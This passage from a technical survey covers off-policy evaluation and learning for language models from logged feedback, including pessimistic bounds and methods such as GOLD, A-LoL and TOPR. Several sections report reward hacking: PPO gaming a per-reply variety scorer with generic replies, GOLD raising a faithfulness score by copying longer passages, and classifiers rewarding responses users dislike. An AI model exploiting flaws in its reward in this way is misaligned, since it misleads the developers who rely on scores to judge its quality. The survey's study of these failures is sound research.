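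V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − L(π*)] + [L(π*) − L(π̂)] + [L(π̂) − V(π̂)].

The second bracket is at most zero because π̂ has the highest L, and the third is at most zero because L never exceeds the true value. The shortfall is therefore at most V(π*) − L(π*), which depends only on how well the log covers π*. Poor coverage of the other candidates does not weaken this bound. If the developer ranks policies by their plain estimates, the third bracket can be large and positive, so a guarantee has to control the error for every policy the search might pick. The coverage conditions for these two cases are called single-policy and all-policy concentrability.

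For years, guarantees for importance weighting still depended on all policies. Gabbianelli, Neu and Papini (2023), in *Importance-Weighted Offline Learning Done Right*, describe the cleanest earlier bound, in which the shortfall is of the order of

C(π*) √(ln(|Π|/δ)/n) + ln(|Π|/δ)/(αn).

Here |Π| is the number of candidates, C(π*) measures how well the log covers π*, and α is the smallest probability that the logging policy gives any response to any prompt. The first term concerns only π*, but the second depends on every response. For 100-token outputs from a vocabulary of 30,000, α is at most 30,000⁻¹⁰⁰, which makes the bound meaningless.

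### How later bounds removed the dependence

London and Sandler (2018), in *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, replaced the covering number with a distance. They treat a policy as a distribution Q over fixed rules, from which the system draws one rule each time it responds. A second distribution P, the prior, must not depend on the log. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all Q,

V(π_Q) ≥ V_τ − √(2(1/τ − V_τ)B / (τ(n − 1))) − 2B / (τ(n − 1)),

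where V_τ is the weighted estimate with propensities below τ raised to τ, and B = KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ). The KL divergence is zero when Q equals P and grows as they move apart. The prior can be centred on the logging policy, which makes staying near that policy cheap. For the simple policies they study, the penalty becomes the squared distance between the new parameters and the logging policy's. They assume full support and known propensities. Their theorem gives a valid lower limit, but no bound on the shortfall from the best policy.

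Gabbianelli and colleagues obtained that bound without a minimum propensity. Their implicit-exploration estimator adds a constant γ to every propensity:

V_IX = (1/n) Σ rᵢ π(yᵢ|xᵢ) / (π0(yᵢ|xᵢ) + γ).

The proof uses the fact that weighted rewards are never negative. A rare response can make an estimate far too high, but no single entry can make it far too low, so only overestimates need strong control. Earlier proofs used symmetric confidence intervals, which were needlessly cautious. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy with the highest V_IX has a shortfall of at most

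ln(2|Π|/δ) / (γn) + 2γ C_γ(π*),

where C_γ(π*) is the average over prompts of Σ π*(y|x) r(x, y) / (π0(y|x) + γ), summed over all responses. This requires independent entries, a finite list of policies, rewards between 0 and 1 and known propensities. A version for infinite classes replaces the logarithm of |Π| with a KL divergence from a prior.

In the example with 100 rare responses and 1,000 entries, the recommended γ is 0.09. With this γ, an approval adds 0.011 to a rare response's estimate instead of 10, and the estimate for "always b" is about 0.46.

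Logarithmic smoothing, which shrinks large weighted rewards gradually, gives a similar result. Sakhi and colleagues prove that the policy with the highest smoothed estimate has a shortfall of at most

λ S_λ(π*) + 2 ln(2|Π|/δ) / (λn), with S_λ(π) = E[w²r² / (1 + λwr)],

where the expectation is over the logging policy's responses. The assumptions are nearly the same, and again only π* needs coverage. They also prove that their confidence limit is always at least as tight as the one from implicit exploration. The difference was small on a chess-endgame dataset: with 16,384 entries the limit was within 3.5% of the true value, compared with 4.1% for implicit exploration and 13.8% for a bound of the 2015 type. In 110 selection tests, plain and self-normalised weighting sometimes chose a policy worse than the logging policy, while the pessimistic methods never did.

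*Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (Ryu, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) derives its bounds from a betting game. A gambler starts with one unit of money and stakes a fraction b of the current total on each log entry. If the entry's weighted reward is Y, the money is multiplied by 1 − b + bY/ν, where ν is a guess at the policy's value. If ν is correct, the game is fair, and the chance that the money ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. Reaching 1/δ is therefore evidence that ν is too low, and the lower limit on the policy's value is the smallest ν at which the money hasn't reached 1/δ. The method averages over all possible stakes b, so it doesn't need a tuned parameter such as γ or λ.

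The resulting shortfall is at most the larger of √(48 Var(π*) F/n) and 12 V(π*) F/n, where Var is the variance of the weighted reward and F grows with the logarithms of n and |Π|. For large logs, a second bound has a smaller constant. The log entries must be independent, but the weights can be arbitrarily large. Using the variance instead of the average square helps most when a policy is close to the logging policy and most users approve. If the two policies are identical and 95% of users approve, the average square is 0.95 and the variance is about 0.05.

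The table applies the published formulas to the example with 102 policies, with "always b" as π* and a total failure probability of 5%.

| Method | Largest shortfall, 1,000 entries | Largest shortfall, 100,000 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit exploration | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Logarithmic smoothing | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Betting | 1.3 (no guarantee) | 0.04 |

Even the best result for 1,000 entries only guarantees a value of 0.29, well below the logging policy's 0.525. The betting method's theoretical advantage doesn't appear at these sizes because of its constants. In practice the method may do better than its guarantee. Ryu and colleagues used it to choose among 48 trained policies on three datasets, and it was either the best selection method or statistically indistinguishable from it.

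### What no method can do

Better estimators can't remove the underlying difficulty. Wang, Agarwal and Dudík (2016), in *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, ask how accurate any estimator can be if nothing is known about how rewards relate to prompts and responses, apart from limits on their mean and variance. When prompts come from a continuous distribution, so that none repeats, the worst-case mean squared error of every estimator is at least

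(E[w²σ²] + E[w²R²]) / (700n),

where σ² is the limit on the reward's variance and R the limit on its mean. Plain weighting and the doubly robust estimate match this up to a constant factor. The result requires a log above a certain size, which can be enormous when the weights are very uneven, so it says more about how the difficulty grows than about how many entries a developer needs.

The second term disappears when the same prompts recur often enough to average the rewards for each response. For a single recurring prompt, *Minimax Off-Policy Evaluation for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) proves that a hybrid estimator called Switch is optimal up to a constant, and that it reduces to ordinary importance weighting in large logs. Chat prompts seldom repeat exactly, so the harsher bound is more relevant. That bound allows quality to vary arbitrarily between similar texts, so a reward model can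 do better if quality varies smoothly. Wang and colleagues use a reward model for this reason in their own version of Switch, relying on it where the importance weights are large. For a language model, the weights are large on responses that are rare in the log, where a classifier has had the least testing.

If the logging policy gives some responses zero probability, more data doesn't help show how good those responses are. Suppose the policy always answers a, which half of users like, and that either everyone likes another response, c, or nobody does. The log is identical in both cases. A learner that picks c with probability p and a otherwise falls short of the best policy by (1 − p)/2 in the first case and by p/2 in the second, so in at least one case it falls short by 0.25 or more, however large the log.

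*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) proves a general version for plain importance weighting. For some reward function, even with infinite data, the learned policy is suboptimal by at least the range of the rewards times the largest probability that any candidate policy puts on unsupported responses. In the paper's illustration, rewards run from −1 to 0, a good policy has a value of −0.1 and a bad one −0.7. If the bad policy puts 60% of its probability on unsupported responses worth −1, the estimate may count these as 0. The bad policy's estimated value then rises to −0.1, the same as the good policy's.

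They compare three remedies. The system can refuse to give unsupported responses, which for text would mean running the old model alongside the new one. It can fill in missing rewards with a model, as a reward classifier does. Training can also exclude policies that put too much probability on unsupported responses. They recommend this last option because it is effective and takes little compute, partly because the average weight in the log estimates how much of a policy's probability is supported.

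Approaches other than pessimism are also defensible. Gabbianelli and colleagues call pessimism's optimality contentious because, for a single recurring prompt, greedy and even optimistic rules meet the same worst-case standard. The advantage of pessimism is that its guarantee improves when the log covers a good policy well.

### Do the assumptions hold for a language model?

Production logs are rarely independent samples. One user may contribute hundreds of entries, and if that user's ratings are similar, they carry much less information than the same number from different people. Operators also update their models, and each update may depend on earlier feedback. *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (Haddouche and Sakhi, 2026) extends the theory to logs from a series of policies, each trained on the data before it. Its bound holds as long as the operator records which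 policy produced each response, but it doesn't solve the problem of correlated ratings from the same user.

Assuming that propensities are known is realistic only if the operator stored them. London and Sandler found that estimating the logging policy first made little difference in their experiments, but these were classification tasks with a single choice per prompt, where errors can't multiply across tokens as they do in text.

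The newer bounds don't require bounded weights, but implicit exploration still works badly for text because it adds the same γ to every propensity. If the average token has a probability of about one half, a 200-token response has a propensity of around 10⁻⁶⁰, which is negligible next to a γ of 0.09. The objective then becomes a constant times Σ rᵢ π(yᵢ|xᵢ), which Lawrence and colleagues used for deterministic logs. The estimated value of any policy that spreads its probability over many responses is practically zero, and the guarantee is vacuous. The version of logarithmic smoothing that Sakhi and colleagues use for learning has the same problem, because it smooths the propensities instead of the weights.

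Their selection method smooths the weights, and it can work for text when the policies are close. In an example with two candidates, the better one has a value of 0.6 and writes 200-token responses, and approval is unrelated to the weights. If the token log-ratios follow the normal model with standard deviation s = 0.1, the largest shortfall is about 0.25 with 1,000 entries and 0.04 with 100,000. At s = 0.3, it is 0.65 with 1,000 entries, which is more than the better candidate's value, and still 0.50 with 100,000.

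Capacity is a bigger obstacle for training. For a model with 8 billion 16-bit parameters, ln|Π| is about 89 billion, and the bound cannot fall below 1 unless the log has more entries than that. A prior centred on the starting model helps, but not enough. Suppose the prior and posterior are normal with the same spread, and fine-tuning moves each parameter by a hundredth of a standard deviation. The KL divergence is then 400,000, and with a million entries the corresponding bound from Gabbianelli and colleagues is above 400. A wider spread would lower the divergence, but the guarantee would then apply to a model with more random noise in its parameters. Choosing among 20 finished models is much easier, since ln(2|Π|/δ) is only 6.7 at δ = 0.05. However, the developer must have trained them without the log used to choose between them.

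The bounds on the shortfall also assume that training finds the candidate with the highest objective, which gradient descent on a neural network doesn't guarantee. If training stops at a policy whose lower limit is ε below the highest, the permitted shortfall grows by ε, which is unknown. A valid lower limit still applies to the policy that training produces. If this limit is higher than the starting model's true value, the new policy is an improvement, even if a better one exists.

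Finally, the rewards must be the true ones. On a rescored log, every theorem here concerns the classifier value V̂, and pessimism protects against sampling noise but not against the classifier's errors. Pessimism may help by accident when the log is small. In the original example with three responses, implicit exploration on 1,000 rescored entries gives "always c" an average estimate of 0.12 and "always b" 0.48, so it usually picks b. With a million entries, the recommended γ is much smaller. The estimates become 0.78 for c and 0.60 for b, so the method picks c, which 90% of users dislike.

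## Training on highly scored logged text

Ordinary fine-tuning on a log makes every logged response more probable. Most methods for training a language model on a log modify this by giving some responses more weight than others, and they don't compute a lower confidence limit. These methods are all based on the same gradient formula and differ in which of its factors they keep.

### The offline policy gradient

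Training changes the model's parameters in the direction that increases the classifier value fastest, which is the gradient ∇V̂. For one prompt, V̂ is the sum of π(y|x) r̂(x, y) over all responses, and only π depends on the parameters. Since ∇π = π ∇log π,

∇V̂ = Σ π(y|x) r̂(x, y) ∇log π(y|x).

This is an average over what the new policy writes. The step used earlier for the value estimate, multiplying and dividing by the propensity, turns it into an average over the log:

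∇V̂ = E[r̂(x, y) · w(x, y) · ∇log π(y|x)], with y from π0.

The last factor is the change that makes a logged response more probable. The score r̂ makes good responses count for more, and w is the importance weight. With recorded feedback, r replaces r̂.

Subtracting a baseline from every score leaves the expected gradient unchanged, as long as the baseline depends only on the prompt. This is because ∇log π, multiplied by the importance weight w, averages to the gradient of the total probability. The total probability is always 1, so its gradient is zero. A good baseline makes the gradient estimate less noisy. The usual choice is the expected score for the prompt, and the score minus this baseline is called the advantage. Without the importance weight, the average is generally not zero, so the baseline affects which policy training produces.

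The table shows what each method uses for the first two factors. GOLD dates from 2020, and R-LoL and A-LoL from 2023.

| Method | In place of the score | In place of the importance weight |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood training | 1 | 1 |
| Filtered fine-tuning | 1 above a threshold, 0 below it | 1 |
| Reward-weighted fine-tuning | the score | 1 |
| GOLD | a reward for each token | the new policy's probability of the token |
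| R-LoL | the score | clipped ratio of the new policy to a reference model |
| A-LoL | the advantage, if positive | the same clipped ratio |

*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes likelihood training, the ordinary kind of fine-tuning, as a policy gradient with a reward of 1 and a baseline of 0, so a response the model already produces reliably gets the same coefficient as one it almost never produces.

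### Filtered and reward-weighted fine-tuning

Filtered fine-tuning trains as usual on the logged responses that score above a threshold. Reward-weighted fine-tuning trains on every logged response and multiplies each one's loss by its score. Neither method needs propensities, so both work on any text that a classifier can score. Both are also stable. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) attributes this to the absence of negative examples, because without them the objective has an upper limit.

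But reward weighting doesn't lead to the best policy. As the same paper shows, its loss is the cross-entropy between the new policy and a distribution proportional to the logging probability times the reward. If the model can represent that distribution and training converges, the result is

π(y|x) = π0(y|x) r̂(x, y) / Σ π0(y′|x) r̂(x, y′),

where the sum runs over all responses y′. In the running example, this policy answers a 66% of the time, b 33% and c 1.8%. Its classifier value is 0.541, compared with 0.5335 for the logging policy, and its true value is 0.5255, compared with 0.525. "Always b" would reach 0.6. Perfect scores would only raise the result to 0.532, so the weighting itself causes most of the shortfall. In general, the average score rises by the variance of the scores divided by their mean, which is very little when most logged responses have similar scores. Further passes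 over the same log don't change the end point. Methods such as STaR and ReST instead repeat the process on text from the updated model, which compounds the effect, including the growth of c.

Adding a constant to every score also changes the result. If the developer adds 9, the weights are nearly equal and the policy stays close to π0. If the developer subtracts 0.5, a gets no weight and the policy answers b 87% of the time and c 13%. With filtering at a threshold of 0.55, the policy answers b 97% of the time and c 3%, for a true value of 0.583. Filtering does better here because it gives equal weight to every example above the threshold, so the classifier's exaggerated score for c gives c no advantage over b.

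Mukherjee and colleagues argue for the opposite preference, on the grounds that a threshold throws away information in the rewards. They justify reward weighting with a lower bound. For any positive number u, u ≥ 1 + log u. Applying this to the importance weight gives, for non-negative rewards,

V̂(π) ≥ E[r̂(x, y) log π(y|x)] + constant, with y from π0.

The expectation is the reward-weighted objective. The two sides of the bound are equal when π = π0, so any policy that scores higher than π0 on the objective also has a higher classifier value. The bound is loose for policies far from π0. For "always b" it is minus infinity, because that policy gives a and c zero probability. The objective can therefore be minus infinity even for a policy with the highest possible true value.

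*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) shows how to tighten the bound. It applies the inequality to π/q, where q is a distribution the developer chooses, and multiplies each reward by q/π0. The bound is then exact at π = q. Setting q to π0 gives plain reward weighting, and setting it to the current policy at every update gives the full offline policy gradient, whose weights are very uneven.

Mukherjee and colleagues use reward weighting to train a model to ask clarifying questions in conversations. The log-probability of a conversation is the sum of the log-probabilities of its turns. The terms for the user's turns don't depend on the model's parameters, so only the model's turns enter the loss. Each of these turns gets the conversation's final reward as its weight, so even a useless question gets a high weight if the conversation ended well.

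A second version standardises the rewards by subtracting the prompt's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation, so that rewards between 9 and 10 don't produce needlessly large and noisy updates. This makes some weights negative, so the lower bound no longer holds. A replacement result bounds the error using a term that depends on the largest importance weight, which can be very large for long text.

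The team generated 500 conversations for each of several question-answering benchmarks. They report that their method produced higher rewards than two versions of supervised fine-tuning and two of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate classifier. Other measures, such as reasoning ability and pedagogical value, also improved. They did not compare their method with PPO or its relative GRPO, which they say would need a reward model for individual tokens.

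### GOLD

Pang and He (2020), in *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations*, made two approximations to the full formula. Their data were human-written questions, summaries and translations, so there were no propensities. They treated all N examples as equally likely under the logging policy, so the denominator of the importance weight was a constant they could ignore. They also replaced the product of token weights with a separate weight for each token, because the product made training slow and sensitive to its settings. The per-token weights correct the choice of the next token but not how often each preceding text occurs.

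The remaining weight is the new policy's own probability of the token. Training therefore gives more weight to tokens that are already likely under the model and less to unusual ones. A minimum weight of up to 0.2 keeps unlikely tokens from being ignored. For the reward, Pang and He mostly used the token probabilities of a model trained by maximum likelihood, on the view that text is good if a person would plausibly have written it.

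On question generation, likelihood training scored 14.2 BLEU. Adding the token weights with a constant reward raised this to 15.0, and using the estimated reward instead raised it to 16.1. With a stronger pretrained model the gain was 1.3 points, and on German–English translation it was 0.8. Human raters also preferred GOLD's output more often than that of likelihood training. However, the model gave high probability to a much narrower range of text. Its perplexity on the question task, which is higher when the model gives human text lower probability, rose from 29 to 158.

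This trade is reasonable when every example is good, but it works less well on a log of mixed quality. If a, b and c were single tokens with the classifier's scores as rewards, GOLD without the floor would maximise Σ π0 r̂ π, the objective that Lawrence and colleagues used for deterministic logs. Because a is so common in the log, always answering a maximises this objective, but that policy's true value is 0.5, which is below the logging policy's.

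### How A-LoL works

Baheti and colleagues call their method Advantage-Leftover Lunch, or A-LoL. It works as follows.

1. Fine-tune a model on the logged responses by likelihood and freeze a copy, the reference model π_ref.
2. Let the reference model answer a small set of validation prompts, and score the answers with the classifier. Train a small network on top of the frozen model to predict the score from the prompt alone. This prediction is the value estimate.
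3. Compute each logged response's advantage A, which is its score minus the value estimate for its prompt. Discard every response with a negative advantage.
4. Start the new policy as a copy of π_ref. Draw the remaining responses with probability proportional to their advantage, and update the policy along A · clip(π/π_ref) · ∇log π. The clip keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which is 0.1 to 1.9 for the recommended ε of 0.9.
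5. Score the policy's answers to the validation prompts during training and keep the best version.

The value estimate lets A-LoL work with one logged response per prompt. If the log has several responses to a prompt, each response's baseline can be the average score of the others. *Efficient Post-training of LLMs for Code Generation With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this baseline and no importance weight.

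A-LoL has four variants. R-LoL uses the plain score instead of the advantage. The reference-free variant sets the ratio to 1, and A-LoL seq clips the ratio of each token separately. A-LoL KL replaces the ratio with a penalty, −β ∇log(π/π_ref), meant to keep the policy near the reference model. But π_ref is frozen, so it drops out of this gradient and the update becomes (A − β) ∇log π. Training then lowers the probability of responses with an advantage below β, and no term keeps the policy near the reference model. That may be why this variant sometimes became unstable late in training and broke down completely on one task.

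### What the approximations cost

A-LoL uses the reference model's probabilities in place of the propensities. In the main experiment, the reference model imitated the logging policy imperfectly. It had 7 billion parameters, while the model that wrote the log had 52 billion. The reference model's answers scored 44.7 on average, while the responses that annotators preferred scored 50.3 on the same prompts.

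Clipping removes most of the remaining correction. In the same experiment, 66% of the ratios for whole responses were above the upper limit and 23% were below the lower one, so only 11% kept their value. With token-by-token clipping, 24% of the ratios were outside the limits. Without clipping, the loss quickly became NaN. A-LoL's published update takes its clip from PPO but differs from PPO's update. In PPO, a good response stops influencing the update once its ratio passes the upper limit, whereas in A-LoL it still influences the update with a weight of 1.9.

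In the running example, the result then depends heavily on the classifier. The value estimate is 0.5335, so A-LoL discards a. With accurate scores it would also discard c, and the policy would learn to answer b every time, which reward weighting can't achieve. With the classifier's scores, b has an advantage of 0.07 and c has an advantage of 0.42. Assume that the reference model matches π0 exactly and training runs to convergence. If the developer draws the remaining entries uniformly, the policy answers b 82% of the time and c 18%, because the ratios for b and c are both at the upper limit and cancel out. The policy's true value is 0.51, lower than the logging policy's. The algorithm instead draws entries in proportion to their advantage, which counts the advantage twice. The share of c then rises to 75%, and the policy has a classifier value of 0.86 and a true value of 0.23. Real training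 runs are short and would stop before convergence.

### A-LoL's tests in 2023

The main test used the Helpful and Harmless dataset, which has 143,000 training conversations, each with a preferred and a rejected response. Baheti and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, using a 1.4-billion-parameter classifier as the reward and a 6.5-billion-parameter reward model for grading. A-LoL trained only on the preferred responses and discarded about a third of them, while DPO used both responses in each pair. The results are averages over three runs.

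| Model | Average score | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 44.7 | 51 |
| Likelihood training | 51.9 | 43 |
| GOLD with the classifier's score | 54.5 | 44 |
| Reward-weighted fine-tuning | 54.8 | 43 |
| R-LoL | 55.1 | 39 |
| A-LoL, reference-free | 56.4 | 41 |
| A-LoL | 57.3 | 42 |
| A-LoL seq. | 57.6 | 40 |
| A-LoL KL | 57.9 | 44 |
| DPO | 58.6 | 67 |
| PPO | 48.0 | 17 |

Likelihood training on the preferred responses achieves more than half of A-LoL seq.'s 12.9-point gain over the reference model. Switching from scores to advantages seems to contribute more to the rest than the importance weight does. Reward-weighted and reference-free A-LoL training differ by 1.6 points, while adding the clipped importance weight to either brings 0.3 to 1.2 points, and scores varied by about half a point between runs. PPO's low score is weak evidence about fresh sampling in general, because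 its models learned to give very short, safe answers and it was only one implementation, with settings tuned on a single run.

The larger grader can only expose mistakes that it doesn't share with the small classifier. Both come from the OpenAssistant project and build on the same family of models, so they probably share some mistakes. Baheti and colleagues also read the 50 preferred responses with the lowest advantages and found that 28 were unsafe or inappropriate and the other 22 were poor. This shows that the classifier was right to reject those responses, but reward hacking would come from bad responses that it scores highly.

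Human annotators compared four of the models with the dataset's preferred responses. On safety, A-LoL seq. won 63% of 49 comparisons and lost 14%, while DPO won 54% of 43 and lost 30%. On helpfulness, A-LoL won 54% of 127 comparisons, A-LoL seq. 49% of 134 and DPO 48% of 138. DPO did not lead here as it had in the automatic grading, and its answers were unusually long and repetitive. However, A-LoL seq.'s lead over DPO in safety wins is about ten points, with a standard error of about the same size. The annotators also saw no output from likelihood training, so the evaluation can't confirm A-LoL's advantage over it.

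A second test trained a 355-million-parameter model to reply to Reddit comments. The reward was the sum of five scores between 0 and 1 for fluency, safety, engagement, likely upvotes and variety of wording. A-LoL seq. raised the total from 2.93 to 3.28 when it trained on upvoted replies, and from 2.87 to 3.18 when it trained on downvoted ones. Discarding responses with negative advantages, which made up 48% of the downvoted replies, evidently makes poor data usable, at least for raising these five scores. The results were measured with the same five scorers, so if the model had exploited a weakness in any of them, that would have looked like an improvement.

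The PPO results show that this can happen. On the upvoted data, PPO raised the sum to 3.06, more than likelihood training did, with replies such as "I'm not sure what you mean." The variety score rose from 0.26 to 0.43 because the scorer rates each reply separately, but across all replies the ratio of distinct words to total words fell from 0.137 to 0.012. The problem appeared only in this ratio, which was not part of the reward.

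Independent measures also helped to judge whether gains were real in a test of answering from a given text, where the reward included a classifier for faithfulness to the source. GOLD raised the faithfulness score from 0.64 to 0.79, but the average length of copied passages grew from 5.4 to 7.3. A-LoL seq. raised the score to 0.91 and cut the average length to 3.4, which is better evidence of improvement. In a preliminary translation experiment, training on a similarity score did not improve measures of overlap with reference translations. Baheti and colleagues consider A-LoL less prone to reward hacking than other methods but not immune, and recommend human evaluation.

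### A case with exact weights

The importance weights are much less of a problem when the model picks from a short list. *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback* (Yuan, 2026) studied a small language model that reads a message and gives each option a probability. Calibrated means that options with a probability of 80% are right 80% of the time. In one task, the model sorted bank customers' messages, choosing from ten options for each. The logging policy followed the starting model 90% of the time and chose at random otherwise. Every propensity was therefore known and at least 0.01, so no weight 1/π0 could exceed 100. The log recorded whether the chosen option was right.

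Yuan compared filtered fine-tuning, which used only the correct logged choices, with a method that also uses the incorrect ones. The second method minimises (r − p)², where p is the model's probability for the logged option and r is 1 if that option was right and 0 if not. The policy thus also acts as a classifier of its own options. With 5,000 log entries, accuracy rose from 85.1% for the starting model to 90.5% with filtering and 93.1% with the squared error. Training on the correct label for every message gave 94.6%. On a harder task, recognising emotions, where more than half of the logged choices were wrong, the accuracies in the same order were 54.0%, 61.5%, 82.7% and 87.1%.

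The formula for the end point of weighted training doesn't predict this gap. When only one option is right, normalising π0 times r gives that option all the probability, so filtering should lose nothing. But each message appears in the log only once, so filtering removes the messages that the starting model got wrong, which are the ones it most needs to learn from. Production chat logs probably have the same problem, since prompts rarely repeat. Filtering also left the model overconfident. Of the bank answers it gave with at least 95% confidence, 5.8% were wrong, compared with 1.4% with the squared error.

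Propensity weights made no measurable difference to accuracy. According to Yuan, this is because the squared error is already lowest at the right probability for each option, whichever policy produced the log, provided the model can represent those probabilities. The logging policy was also close to the starting model, so this was an easy case. Yuan did not test counterfactual risk minimization or a doubly robust method. Yuan simulated the feedback from known labels and ran filtered fine-tuning only once for each setting.

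In one failed experiment in the study, the reward depended on the policy, which violates an assumption behind the policy gradient. Yuan rewarded the model for how well the probability it gave its choice predicted whether that choice was right. If the right option has a probability of 0.6 and a wrong one 0.05, choosing the right one earns 1 − 0.4² = 0.84, and choosing the wrong one earns 1 − 0.05² = 0.9975. Training therefore favoured unlikely wrong answers, and accuracy on a sentiment task fell from 64% to 11%. A frozen classifier avoids this particular failure because its scores don't depend on the policy.

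### Comparisons since 2023

Baheti and colleagues' experiments still appear to be the broadest comparison of these methods on the same data. Later work mostly tests one or two of them against something new. *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (2024), for example, considers A-LoL as one possible loss for training on a fixed set of games that a model played against itself.

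Two methods from 2025 return to importance weights for ordinary fine-tuning on good examples. DFT, from *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025), multiplies each token's loss by the model's own probability of the token, which is GOLD's weight with a reward of 1. iw-SFT instead uses the ratio of the model's probability to a reference model's, clipped between 0.2 and 1.8. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) runs both as baselines and reports that its own method ends up ahead of iw-SFT, although the two behave similarly during training.

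Filtering and A-LoL both drop low-scored responses, but methods that learned from them did better in two other tests. In *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2023) trained a model on both toxic and non-toxic comments to estimate the value of each possible next token, then used the estimates to steer generation. This produced fewer toxic outputs than fine-tuning on the non-toxic comments alone. They also tried multiplying the likelihood loss by an exponential of the advantage, but found it somewhat unstable for language models. *EmoDistill* (2026) makes the most direct comparison with A-LoL, using negotiating agents. Both methods started from the same fine-tuned model, but the alternative also learned from utterances with negative advantages. It achieved higher utility than A-LoL on one negotiation dataset when those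 utterances had a moderate influence on training.

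## Training on low-scored logged text

Filtering and A-LoL discard low-scored responses. As in Yuan's experiments, this loses the most information on the prompts where a model most needs to improve, even if the log has several attempts at each prompt. Suppose the log has 20 attempts at each of two questions, and the model answers one correctly in 90% of attempts and the other in 10%. Filtering keeps about 18 examples for the easy question and about two for the hard one. It discards the failures, although they are evidence about which answers to avoid.

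Giving low-scored responses a negative coefficient can ruin the model when it trains on logged text. This is the obvious way to use such responses, because training then lowers their probability.

### Why the push has no floor

In a simple example, a prompt has two possible responses, one good and one bad, and the logging policy writes each half the time. The model has one parameter, z, and gives the bad response probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Training starts at z = 0. With a reward of −1, each logged copy of the bad response changes z in proportion to −(1 − p). Multiplying this by the importance weight, p/0.5, gives −2p(1 − p).

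| Probability of the bad response | Push without the weight | Push with the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.1 | −0.90 | −0.18 |
| 0.01 | −0.99 | −0.02 |
| 0.001 | −1.00 | −0.002 |

Without the weight, the updates lower z faster as the response becomes less likely, and they continue after the model has stopped writing the response because it is still in the log. After 100 updates with a step size of 1, z is about −99 and p is around 10⁻⁴³. With the weight, z is about −5, p is 0.5%, and the updates have almost stopped. This is because unweighted training maximises −log p, which has no upper limit, while weighted training minimises p, which can't fall below zero.

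The runaway parameter does no harm in this example because all the probability goes to the good response. But a language model uses the same parameters for everything it writes, so extreme changes to them damage other text. The probability taken from a bad response can also go to unlogged responses that are worse.

### Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE

REINFORCE is the plain policy-gradient algorithm, which Williams published in 1992 for fresh samples. Its naive offline version applies the same update to logged text without an importance weight. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* proposes a method, TOPR, that treats good and bad responses differently:

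- if r ≥ 0, the update is r · ∇log π;
- if r < 0, the update is r · min(π/π0, 1) · ∇log π.

Good responses get the same update as in reward-weighted fine-tuning, without an importance weight. The weight would be close to zero for a good response that the model rarely writes, so the model would learn very slowly from it. For bad responses, the weight shrinks the update as the model becomes less likely to write them, and capping it at 1 stops a single response with a huge ratio from dominating. The paper proves that this objective has an upper limit, and that it would have none if the weight on bad responses had any fixed minimum above zero.

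The inequality u ≥ 1 + log u, which justifies reward weighting, also explains the asymmetry between positive and negative rewards. When the reward is positive, the inequality makes the unweighted objective a lower bound on the policy's value. Multiplying by a negative reward reverses the inequality, so the objective can rise while the value falls.

If every response had its own parameter and training ran to convergence, TOPR would reach the same reward-weighted policy over the good responses with or without the bad examples. Any benefit from the bad examples must therefore come from faster learning or from generalisation to other responses and prompts.

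In the main experiments, Llama 3 8B wrote 16 solutions to each of the 7,473 GSM8K training problems, and each method made one pass through this fixed set. Rewards were 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one, with no baseline and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. The data started on-policy and became more off-policy with every update.

Naive REINFORCE did well at first and then collapsed. By the end, the vast majority of its outputs were degenerate and lacked an answer in the required form. PPO stopped improving because most examples soon passed its clipping limits, 1.2 for good responses and 0.8 for bad ones. DPO did better than both, but TOPR reached the highest accuracy and was the only one of the four to reduce unusable answers significantly. Training on the correct solutions alone was stable but substantially less accurate.

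The evidence for TOPR's exact weights is weaker. Plain importance weighting did equally well in the default setting, but fell behind when the team made 60% of the examples incorrect and raised the limit on the size of each gradient from 1 to 100. It then produced 31% unusable answers, compared with 12% for the starting model, while TOPR still improved on that model. A variant that capped the weight at 1 for both good and bad responses reached a slightly higher peak accuracy than TOPR, but failed when correct solutions had little influence on training. The fading weight on bad responses thus seems to matter more than the special treatment of good ones, except when good responses are rare.

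### How a baseline changes the solution

On a log without importance weights, a baseline V affects where training ends. The expected update is

E[(r − V) ∇log π] = E[r ∇log π] − V · E[∇log π], with y from π0.

The last expectation is the gradient of ordinary likelihood training on the log. Lowering the baseline by δ therefore adds δ times this gradient to the update, which trains the model to imitate bad responses as well as good ones. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) also describes a lowered baseline as a penalty that makes the model imitate an older policy. Raising the baseline pushes the model away from the logged responses.

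Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, worked out where this training ends if every response has its own parameter. As long as V is below the logging policy's average reward, the result is

π(y) = max(0, π0(y)(r(y) − V) − τ) / (average reward − V),

where τ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Applied to the running example with the classifier's scores, whose average is 0.5335, the formula gives the following policies.

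| Baseline | a | b | c | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66% | 33% | 2% | 0.526 |
| 0.4 | 52% | 43% | 4% | 0.527 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 87% | 13% | 0.533 |
| 0.52 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.600 |

A higher baseline concentrates the policy on fewer responses. A baseline of 0.52 removes even c, the response that the classifier overrates, because π0(r̂ − V) is small for any response that is rare in the log. It would remove an excellent rare response for the same reason.

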